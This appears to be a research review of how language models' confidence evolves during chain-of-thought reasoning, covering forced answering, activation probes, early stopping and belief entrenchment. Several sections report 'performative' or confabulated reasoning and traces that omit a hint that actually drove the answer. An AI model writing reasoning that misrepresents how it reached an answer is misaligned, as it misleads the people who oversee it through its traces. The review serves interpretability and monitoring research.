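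Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Welch and colleagues measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one and about 0 if confidence ranks the answers randomly. On MathVista, a set of math problems with images, a step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4% but cut the ratio from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the model trained to reason had an accuracy of 80.3% but a ratio of 0.011, so its confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were right.

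The researchers then used forced answering to follow the probability of the final answer through Qwen3-VL-8B's traces on MathVista. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. They read this as support for their explanation, but the evidence is weak. They tracked whichever answer each trace ended in, and choosing answers that way tends to produce a rising probability by itself.

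On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as an image, the models were more confident when their reasoning traces mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so the amount of text cannot explain the pattern. But the correlation does not show that the mentions caused the confidence, since a model that is already sure of an answer may name it more often.

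To test for cause, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the final answer in a trace and recalculated the answer's probability. They kept the answer fixed, so accuracy could not change. As a control, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions where the trace named the final answer.

| | OK-VQA | MathVista |
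|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| With reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer mentions blanked out | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens blanked out | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, removing the mentions reversed almost all of the damage, which is good evidence that the model's confidence depended on having already written the answer. Most OK-VQA answers are a word or two, and the traces average about 50 tokens, so by the end the model may have little left to do but repeat a word. On MathVista, removing the mentions recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The calculation steps that remain may still determine the answer, as "360 ÷ 5" does in the car problem. Blanking out numbers can also disrupt the calculation itself, which may be why the random blanks did harm on MathVista. The mathematical results therefore give much less support to the idea that explicit mentions drive the effect.

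### Asking the model to answer again

Welch and colleagues also tested an extreme case, using 200 random MathVista questions. Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered, then reasoned further and answered again over several rounds, with all its earlier reasoning and answers left in the conversation. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. A total of zero means a probability of 100%, −0.01 means about 99%, and −0.5 means about 61%. The totals were clearly below zero for the first answers but close to zero after one more round, and the researchers say that accuracy did not improve to match.

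This shows that a model can become almost certain of an answer when it has a previous answer to copy. Language models are very good at continuing repeated text, and the earlier answer was in the conversation in exactly the format the model had to reuse. An ordinary trace contains no completed answer like this until the end, so the experiment does not show how much confidence in normal reasoning comes from copying. Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning that converges on the same conclusion is enough to produce this effect, even if the answer doesn't appear word for word. This experiment cannot test that claim because the answer always appeared. Researchers could test it by hiding the earlier answers but keeping the reasoning, or by inserting a wrong answer and checking whether the model became equally sure of it.

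An earlier study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), also asked models for a second answer. It measured confidence partly by whether models kept their answers when asked to think again, and found that the tendency to change them varied widely. A request to reconsider may suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong, so a model that switches was not necessarily unsure to begin with.

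## Sentence-by-sentence tracking on mathematics and logic problems

To see when a model's confidence changes during reasoning, Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of the trace. They tested three open-weight reasoning models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B) on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of multi-step logic puzzles. In most of the traces they analyzed, confidence stayed near its starting level until it jumped at a single sentence, and then remained high.

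### Guesses and the commitment boundary

Let p_i be the step confidence after i sentences, which is the probability of the currently favoured answer. Then p_0 is its confidence with no reasoning and p_n its confidence after the full trace of n sentences. Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the two:

τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0)

They use it to divide the trace into three stages:

- **No guess:** p_i is at or below τ.
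- **Temporary guess:** p_i is above τ, but the forced answer differs from the model's final answer.
- **Final guess:** p_i is above τ, and the forced answer matches the final one.

Suppose the model's final answer is 15 and its confidence starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.96, so τ is 0.58. A forced answer of 12 with confidence 0.40 counts as no guess, 12 at 0.70 is a temporary guess, and 15 at 0.90 is a final guess.

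The commitment boundary i* is the sentence at which confidence rises most:

Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}, and i* = argmax Δ_i

Every trace has a largest rise, so this formula gives a boundary even when confidence grows smoothly. If nineteen sentences each added 0.03 and one added 0.04, the boundary would be at the sentence that added 0.04. The evidence for a sudden commitment is therefore how much larger the largest rise is than the others.

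In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest in the median trace, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 4.9 across 3,119 traces. A perfectly smooth trajectory would give a ratio of 1, and random variation would not produce a ratio near 4.6. If a trace had 30 rises with exponentially distributed sizes, the average largest rise would be only about a third bigger than the average second largest.

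Scalena and colleagues also rescaled each trajectory to start at 0 and end at 1. On MATH-500, most of gpt-oss-20b's values were close to 0 or 1. The researchers do not give an equivalent of the 4.6 figure for Qwen3-14B or Gemma, which showed a noisier pattern and often had high confidence in other answers before the boundary.

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the benchmark. Gemma typically reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ in every analyzed trace.

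In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found similar sharp jumps in the probability of the correct answer, which appeared consistently when a model arrived at that answer. They studied two models with 32 billion parameters, one trained on about 800,000 examples and the other on about 1,000 reasoning traces. They multiplied the probabilities of all the digits in an answer, so a shared first digit could not cause a false match. To find the jumps, they compared the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it.

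*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes forcing a model to answer after each reasoning step and tracking how its answers change. Answers without probabilities cannot show whether a change was sudden. If the probability of one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the most likely answer switches even though the model's confidence has barely changed.

### Why averages look gradual

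Averaging many sudden jumps can produce a smooth curve. In each of these three invented traces, the answer's probability jumps from 0.20 to 0.95, but at a different time.

| Share of trace completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trace 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trace 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

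The average at each point depends mostly on how many traces have already jumped. It rises by 0.25 at each of the first three intervals, but no trace ever has a probability of 0.45 or 0.70, so the rise doesn't show that the model is steadily gathering evidence. The average curves that Welch and colleagues found for right and wrong answers on MathVista could also be made up of such jumps.

Lining the traces up at their largest rise before averaging would reveal the jumps, but it would also create a false jump if confidence rose gradually with some random noise, since every trace's largest rise would fall at the same place on the chart. The 4.6 ratio avoids both problems because Scalena and colleagues calculated it within each trace.

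### Which traces the study includes

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, as well as those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore describe how confidence rises, but not how often it does.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces. In 35 it is right from the start, in 15 it ends with a wrong answer, in 10 its confidence in the correct answer rises by less than 0.5, and in 40 it rises by more. The analysis would include only those 40, so confidence would rise in every trace it covered, whatever happened in the other 60. The actual study sampled 8,000 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 alone, 16 per problem, but its comparison of the largest rises covers 3,119 traces.

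Filtering traces by how they end can make average confidence rise, but it does not explain why the rises are sudden. A total rise of 0.5 could just as well come in ten steps of 0.05 as in a single sentence.

The filter limits what the study can contribute to the dispute over self-persuasion. It keeps traces that end with high confidence in the correct answer, and these almost always end correctly, so the sample contains few cases in which a model reasons its way to a confident mistake. The filter also removes questions that the model could answer correctly at once, where it may have decided before the trace began. Including them would probably move the typical commitment point earlier.

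### Changing the numbers in a trace

If a model settles its answer at the boundary, changes to the text before the boundary should matter more than changes after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this by raising or lowering a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by between 1 and 5. They then forced the model to give a new answer and checked whether it matched the original.

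| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions differ in more than where the text was changed. To test the text before the boundary, the researchers cut off the rest of the trace, so the model had no later working from which to recover the correct numbers. To test the text after the boundary, they kept the whole trace, including everything that had led to the answer, unaltered. Altering the early numbers while keeping the later text would be a fairer comparison.

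Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model evidently also uses this text when it conflicts with the earlier working. Cutting off the later text doesn't change the answer when the two agree.

The sensitivity to early changes is evidence that the model uses its working to reach the answer. If it had chosen the answer in advance and written the calculation only as a justification, altering the calculation should have mattered less. However, the experiment does not separate changes to the steps from changes to the result. A sentence at the boundary may state the result, as in "so the total is 204". Changing 204 to 207 could then change the forced answer because the model copies the number, even if it ignores the steps that produced it.

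Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. It often looks like real deliberation. Sentences began with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" about equally often before and after the boundary. In Qwen3-14B, for example, about 12% of sentences on each side began with "but". Hwang and colleagues also found "wait" on both sides of the jump. Before the jump, the word more often introduced a revision, and after it, a check of a result the model had already reached. So a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the model has settled on an answer.

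Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may still affect the model's internal confidence or help with follow-up questions. Their experiments measured only the forced answer.

### Temporary guesses

Before reaching the boundary, models sometimes made a temporary guess, becoming confident in an answer they later abandoned. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b made no temporary guesses in 59% of the traces analyzed, one in 26%, and two or more in 15%. The median trace length was 428 tokens with no temporary guesses, 609 with one, and 904 with two or more. Temporary guesses had an average probability of 0.69.

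That figure alone does not show that the model was overconfident, because temporary guesses include only answers that the model later replaced. If the model had 69% confidence in each of 100 early answers, kept the 69 that were right, and replaced the 31 that were wrong, its confidence would have been well calibrated, yet every temporary guess would be wrong.

When gpt-oss-20b attempted a problem again, it tended to make the same guesses. For a typical pair of traces, 71% of the distinct guesses across both appeared in each. The shared guesses also appeared at more similar points than chance would predict. This suggests that many guesses come from the structure of the problem, such as a tempting intermediate result, rather than from random choices of wording.

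The results also varied by type of problem. On ZebraLogic, temporary guesses outnumbered points with no guess even when Scalena and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70% of the distance between starting and final confidence. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b made very few temporary guesses, whereas Gemma and Qwen3-14B made more. Low confidence followed by a single jump therefore describes gpt-oss-20b on mathematics better than it describes all three models on logic puzzles.

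### Stopping at the boundary

Finding the boundary by forced answering requires a complete trace and a separate measurement after every sentence, so it cannot save any computation. Scalena and colleagues instead trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to predict the current stage from the model's activations while the model is still writing. They stopped the reasoning once the probe predicted "final guess" for a set number of sentences in a row.

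For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first such prediction saved 39% of the trace's tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, which fell from 80% to about 71%. Waiting for five predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length did worse, with accuracy as low as 57%.

The researchers then used the same probe on the other benchmarks, this time waiting for two predictions in a row before stopping the model. It saved 25% of tokens on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. Across all three models, the largest median saving was 55%. With Qwen3-14B, the probe signalled too soon, before the boundary, in up to 21% of traces on one benchmark. The results support the idea that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is settled, but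 using that information to stop early can lower accuracy by several points.

### The chance of success if the model continues

The step where a forced answer's probability jumps is not necessarily the hardest or most important one. In an easy calculation, the probability may jump at the last line even though the model's chance of success has hardly changed.

Bachmann and colleagues estimate that chance by resampling continuations and call it the "potential" of a partial trace. When the potential rises sharply, the model has passed a point where many other attempts fail.

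These trajectories also contain sudden rises, but they have long flat stretches and sharp drops too. The table gives the share of each model's correct AIME 2024 traces that have each feature. Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Sharp rise | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 40% |
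| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% |

In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to minimize a quantity that depended on the dimensions of a box. It first tried a standard inequality that was valid but too weak for this problem, and the potential fell sharply because most continuations from there failed. This attempt recovered, and the potential rose when the model identified two of the variables as interchangeable and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The potential also jumped after a simple arithmetic step that the model often got wrong.

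The steps that are hard for a model can be easy for a person. In another trace, a Qwen2.5 model set up a system of two equations and solved for the first unknown with a small increase in potential. The large increase came when it substituted that value to find the second unknown, a step most people would find easy.

Bachmann and colleagues attribute some of the drops in reasoning models to overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer, discards it and tries a flawed alternative. This could be compatible with the stable confidence that Scalena and colleagues found after the boundary. If a model leaves the right answer and later returns to it, the return may be the largest rise in the trace, and so become the boundary. The findings may also differ because the studies used different problems and mostly different models. Measuring both quantities on the same traces would show how often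 a model discards an answer it had apparently committed to.

There is some evidence that the text before an answer contains useful reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening parts of traces written by Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. As little as 20% of a trace substantially improved the smaller model's accuracy, including on problems it had been unable to solve. Persuasive text could make the model more confident, but it would improve accuracy only if it also pointed towards the right answer.

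Bachmann and colleagues also measured "stability", which is how likely continuations were to reach the trace's own final answer, right or wrong. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and in examples from two Qwen2.5 models, stability followed similar trajectories for both. A model can therefore settle on an answer early in its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right.

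### Experiments from the Alignment Forum

In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, posted on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) also tried to track a model's answer as it formed, using a logic problem. To distinguish the parts of the model's reasoning that influenced the answer from those that only sounded plausible, they cut off its reasoning partway and asked how confident it was in the final answer.

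*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a project that builds on this work, points out that a model could recognize such a question as a test and report a plausible figure that did not match its internal state. The project gave Gemma-3-27B 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the choices for each cut to the correct answer and one wrong one. It then used simple probes, rather than the model's own reports, to try to identify the correct answer from the model's activations at each of the last 100 tokens of its reasoning.

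The probes did little better than chance until about the last 40 tokens, and they matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The traces averaged 260 tokens, so the answer became readable after roughly 85% of the reasoning. That is much later than the 13% to 23% that Scalena and colleagues report for Gemma 4.

Differences in the models and methods could explain much of the gap. Gemma 4 ran as a reasoning model, whose traces can include long checks after the answer is settled, whereas Gemma-3-27B wrote a short analysis and then its choice. Each probe also used the activations at a single token, so it would miss relevant information spread over many tokens, while a forced answer can draw on everything the model has written. The project's author suggests comparing probes with forced answers on the same traces, and building probes that combine information from the whole trace.

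## Easy and hard questions in two large reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues compared probes against forced answers on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used a fairly easy benchmark, MMLU-Redux, and a hard one, GPQA-Diamond. On the easy questions, they could usually predict a model's final answer almost from the start of its reasoning. On the hard ones, the answer became predictable only as the reasoning went on.

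### Reading the answer from a partial trace

A simple linear probe uses the activations at a single token. An attention probe uses the activations at every token up to a given point and predicts the answer from a weighted combination of them, with the weights learned in training. It can give most of the weight to the few tokens where the model draws a conclusion.

Boppana and colleagues trained a separate attention probe for each layer of each model. They cut MMLU traces at random points, gave the probe the activations up to the cut, and used the letter the model eventually chose as the label. Because the cuts were random, the probe learned to predict that letter from any point in a trace.

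On new MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted the letter of the model's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. The best linear probe was correct 32% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. The researchers conclude that the model does not store its answer in a readable form at every token.

The researchers reused the MMLU probes for GPQA-Diamond because further training on about 20 of its questions made almost no difference. The probes were less accurate there than on MMLU, averaging 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b.

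The third method used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. The monitor read only the text of the partial trace and had to predict which letter the reasoning model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. It was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

### The effect of difficulty

On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace. The probes could often predict the answer from activations on the question, before any reasoning. The monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

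"Near chance" is only approximate. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA-Diamond traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40% of questions, so at least one was right on the other 60%. The better of the two must therefore have been right on at least 30% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

Boppana and colleagues measured the contrast by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference in slope between the probe and the monitor at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 20% to 95%, their average slopes over the whole trace are 0.10 and 0.75, a difference of 0.65. If both follow the same path, the difference is zero. They also compared forced answers with the monitor in this way.

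| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference nearly disappears on hard questions in DeepSeek-R1 but only halves in gpt-oss-120b. Boppana and colleagues call a large difference a sign of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it is already confident in.

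However, the measure mostly reflects how far behind the probe the monitor starts, and some of that gap is inevitable. At the beginning of a trace, the monitor has no reasoning to read and is instructed not to guess, while the probe already has the model's activations on the question. A large difference therefore shows that the question alone was nearly enough to determine the answer, not that the text misrepresented what the model was doing.

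The researchers also ran the MMLU comparison on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits the pattern for difficulty, since a small model may have to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory. But the full model also differs in architecture and training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

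### Changes of mind

Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark apparent changes of mind (backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations). In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The monitor marked 2.0% of steps in these traces as changes of mind, compared with 4.5% in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

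The paper's abstract says changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. These figures support only the weaker claim that changes of mind are about twice as common when confidence is not high throughout. The comparison group also includes any trace that dipped below 90%, even if its confidence never shifted much.

The link between shifts in the probe's confidence and changes of mind was unreliable at the level of single steps. The researchers checked whether a change of mind followed within ten steps when the probability of the probe's top answer changed by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next. On MMLU, changes of mind were about twice as likely after such a shift in DeepSeek-R1. In gpt-oss-120b, they followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of the windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared in DeepSeek-R1 and reversed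 in gpt-oss-120b. The results also varied a lot with the size of the shift and the number of steps.

### Two traces from MMLU

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate these patterns. In the first, the question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, and it stayed that high throughout. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

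The second question was what "print tuple[0]" would output in Python 3, given a list of values. In Python 2, this command prints the first value, but in Python 3 it causes an error because "print" needs parentheses. The probe first predicted B, the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions. It then corrected itself, and the probe's prediction switched too.

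The second trajectory shows the risk of early exit. It looked like steady progress towards an answer until step 38, but stopping the model at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer. Boppana and colleagues report that their probes could save up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At the thresholds for which they give full results, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on both benchmarks. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In an online summary, they give the lower figure of "up to 68%".

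### Flat and rising trajectories in other models

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found similar variety in eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not specifically to reason. Two were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The other three were distilled models, trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made each model answer after every paragraph of its reasoning and tracked the probability of its final answer.

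The final answer differed from the initial one in 65% of cases for the distilled models, but only 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models' confidence usually stayed flat, except on difficult questions such as those in GPQA. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer rose clearly, often with a sharp jump near the end. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B was often flat, while QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

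The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table shows accuracy without and with reasoning. CSQA tests common sense, and the LSAT is the American law school admission test.

| | Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 19% → 86% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 86% → 89% | 86% → 86% |
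| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 32% → 89% | 37% → 80% |
| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 42% → 63% | 38% → 61% |

Qwen3-32B gained 57 points from reasoning on analytical questions and none on common-sense questions, so a model can depend on its reasoning for one task and not for another. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding about difficulty.

The distilled model's 19% on CSQA needs a different explanation. With five options per question, that is no better than guessing, yet the instruction-tuned model from the same Qwen2.5 family scored 87%. The distilled model more likely failed because it had to answer immediately than because it lacked the knowledge. Some of the steep rise in distilled models may therefore come from forced answering, which also gave misleading results in Boppana and colleagues' smaller models.

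### Reasoning for show, or a check that changed nothing

A flat, high trajectory has at least two explanations. The model may be producing text that has no bearing on its answer, or it may be checking the answer and finding nothing wrong. If a well-calibrated model is 95% confident and checks every answer perfectly, it would change only one answer in twenty, and the other nineteen trajectories would stay high.

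We cannot distinguish between these explanations using Boppana and colleagues' high-confidence group, because it excludes every trace in which a check lowered the probe's confidence below 90%. A better comparison would include all the traces that started above 90% and count how many later had a change of answer, and how often the new answer was correct.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer a model proposes in its trace with its final one. Across several benchmarks, the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. This further checking usually left the answer unchanged. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which suggests that they were not putting the effort where it was most needed.

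Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to rule out useful checking more directly. They estimated the probability of the correct answer by converting activations at a model's intermediate layers into token probabilities. They labeled a step "confabulated" if this probability barely changed and disagreed with whether the text had reached the answer. Across 314 traces containing such steps, the model's answer never changed during any of them. That result is nearly guaranteed, because they had selected steps where the probability barely changed.

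Their experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing the confabulated steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did, so the final answer evidently did not depend on the wording of the confabulated steps. But removing a successful check would not change the answer either, so this result is also compatible with both explanations.

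We could distinguish them by checking whether the model changes its answer when its reasoning points to a different one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five instruction-tuned models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Probes on the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers inserted misleading reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

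*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found the same with addition. Dalton gave two versions of Olmo-3-7B complete traces containing mistakes for ten problems they could solve without reasoning. One version then answered all ten wrong, and the other answered seven wrong. A mistake in a model's checks would therefore have affected its answers, which makes it harder to dismiss the reasoning as mere show. Neither experiment shows whether the models' own checks are good at finding real mistakes.

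Cox and colleagues also suggest why a model might ignore its own reasoning. When the model is already confident, deriving the answer again is a poor use of limited computation, and if the new reasoning disagrees with its first answer, the error may be in the reasoning. They could change the instruction-tuned models' answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations, but had little success with the one reasoning model they tried.

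The shape of a confidence trajectory also doesn't show whether the reasoning text is honest. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and studied cases where the model switched to that option. In the reasoning models, confidence in the hinted answer was high and flat even when the model openly credited the hint, so the trace disclosed the reason for an answer that was already settled. In some distilled models, confidence rose during the trace although the model never acknowledged the hint, so the trace influenced the answer but left out the reason. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) treats a rising probability of the final answer as evidence that models use their reasoning. This is a reasonable test of whether the reasoning influences the answer, but not of whether it is honest.

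### Whose confidence a probe measures

A probe's 95% probability is its estimate of what the model will answer. The model might already have represented the answer, or its activations might only contain information about the question that the probe uses to compute the answer. Boppana and colleagues tried to exclude the second possibility by training a probe on random labels, and that probe did no better than chance. But random labels contain no pattern to learn, so even a probe capable of solving the questions would fail this test. Their forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces them.

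A probe might also pick up the option that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes to predict the next option mentioned and the final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task, they applied the probes to Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model first named a wrong option. The probes identified that option 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance.

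Han and colleagues got a different result for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues'. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above for the next option. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was not simply solving the questions. This supports Boppana and colleagues' reading of their probes, though Han and colleagues caution that it does not show when the model committed to its answer.

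Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the model's own preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether a sum was even, and had it write a few lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability is that of the model continuing with a phrase that gives the verdict. They counted the preference as settled once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, and never switched sides afterwards. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, on average, in responses where the verdict came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The model's own probabilities can therefore settle before its answer is visible, but these tasks are much simpler than those in MMLU.

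Dalton's addition experiments show why an early answer may not be settled. Without reasoning, the two versions of Olmo-3-7B answered 98% and 99% of 100 four-digit problems correctly. When Dalton interrupted them two-thirds of the way through a trace, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, then recovered to about 90% or more once the reasoning was complete. The models may still have had the information they needed when interrupted, but the unfinished calculation made them likely to reply with a partial result.

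A probe that found the correct sum at the start of such a trace would correctly predict the final answer, but not the answer the model would give if interrupted later in the trace. Dalton recommends checking whether the model's probabilities favour the answer a probe finds, and whether they continue to do so through the later steps.

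## Testing whether belief changes are predictable

Probes and forced answers can show when a model settles on an answer, but not whether it had good reason to. To study this, He and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier belief predicted the direction in which that belief would change. An ideal Bayesian's beliefs have the martingale property, which rules out such predictions. They found that models reasoning step by step usually moved further in the direction they already leaned, a tendency the researchers call belief entrenchment.

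### The Martingale Score

The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The models answered yes-or-no questions in three domains: forecasting, value-laden questions and paper decisions. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the paper decisions, a model played a senior reviewer at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and decided whether to accept a submission based on its abstract and reviews.

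Each model reasoned step by step in some settings and debated a copy of itself in others. It did both with no special instructions, with instructions to consider that it might be wrong, and with instructions to argue only for its existing belief. Six models, three domains and these three conditions make 54 settings for step-by-step reasoning and 54 for debate, each with more than 100 questions.

A separate model, usually GPT-4o, acted as a judge. It estimated the probability of "yes" before the first step and again after each step. For each setting, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

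Δb = β₀ + β₁b

Here b is the belief before a step and Δb is the change that follows. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. It is zero for an ideal Bayesian and positive if high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

A small slope can have a large effect over a whole trace. Suppose the slope is 0.05 per step and the line predicts no change at a belief of 0.5. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 start 0.6 apart, and the gap grows by 5% at each step. After ten steps the gap is 0.6 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 0.98, and the beliefs are about 0.99 and 0.01. The straight line must fail at the eleventh step, because it would take the beliefs above 1 and below 0.

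### Results in three domains

Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive, and 48 of those were significantly positive. The table gives the number of positive scores and the average score in each domain.

| | Step by step, positive | Step by step, average | Debate, positive | Debate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.04 | 6 of 18 | −0.01 |
| ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 0.07 |
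| Paper decisions | 15 of 18 | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.14 |

He et al. report step-by-step averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper decisions. The last figure matches an average that ignores minus signs. With the signs included, the average is about 0.057.

All three negative step-by-step scores came from paper decisions in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. Those instructions should have made the scores more positive. This may be because the one-sided arguments led to the same verdict on most papers. If beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 both end at 0.1, the higher one falls further, so the slope is negative.

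Instructions to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with them, 0.075 with no instructions and 0.082 with one-sided instructions, and the confidence intervals overlap. DeepSeek-R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other five models. It was the only reasoning model of the six, but one model is not enough to show that training to reason caused the difference.

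The researchers conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. Their scores support this for forecasting, where none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero, and to a lesser extent for ChangeMyView. But for paper decisions, the average score was more than twice as high with debate as with step-by-step reasoning.

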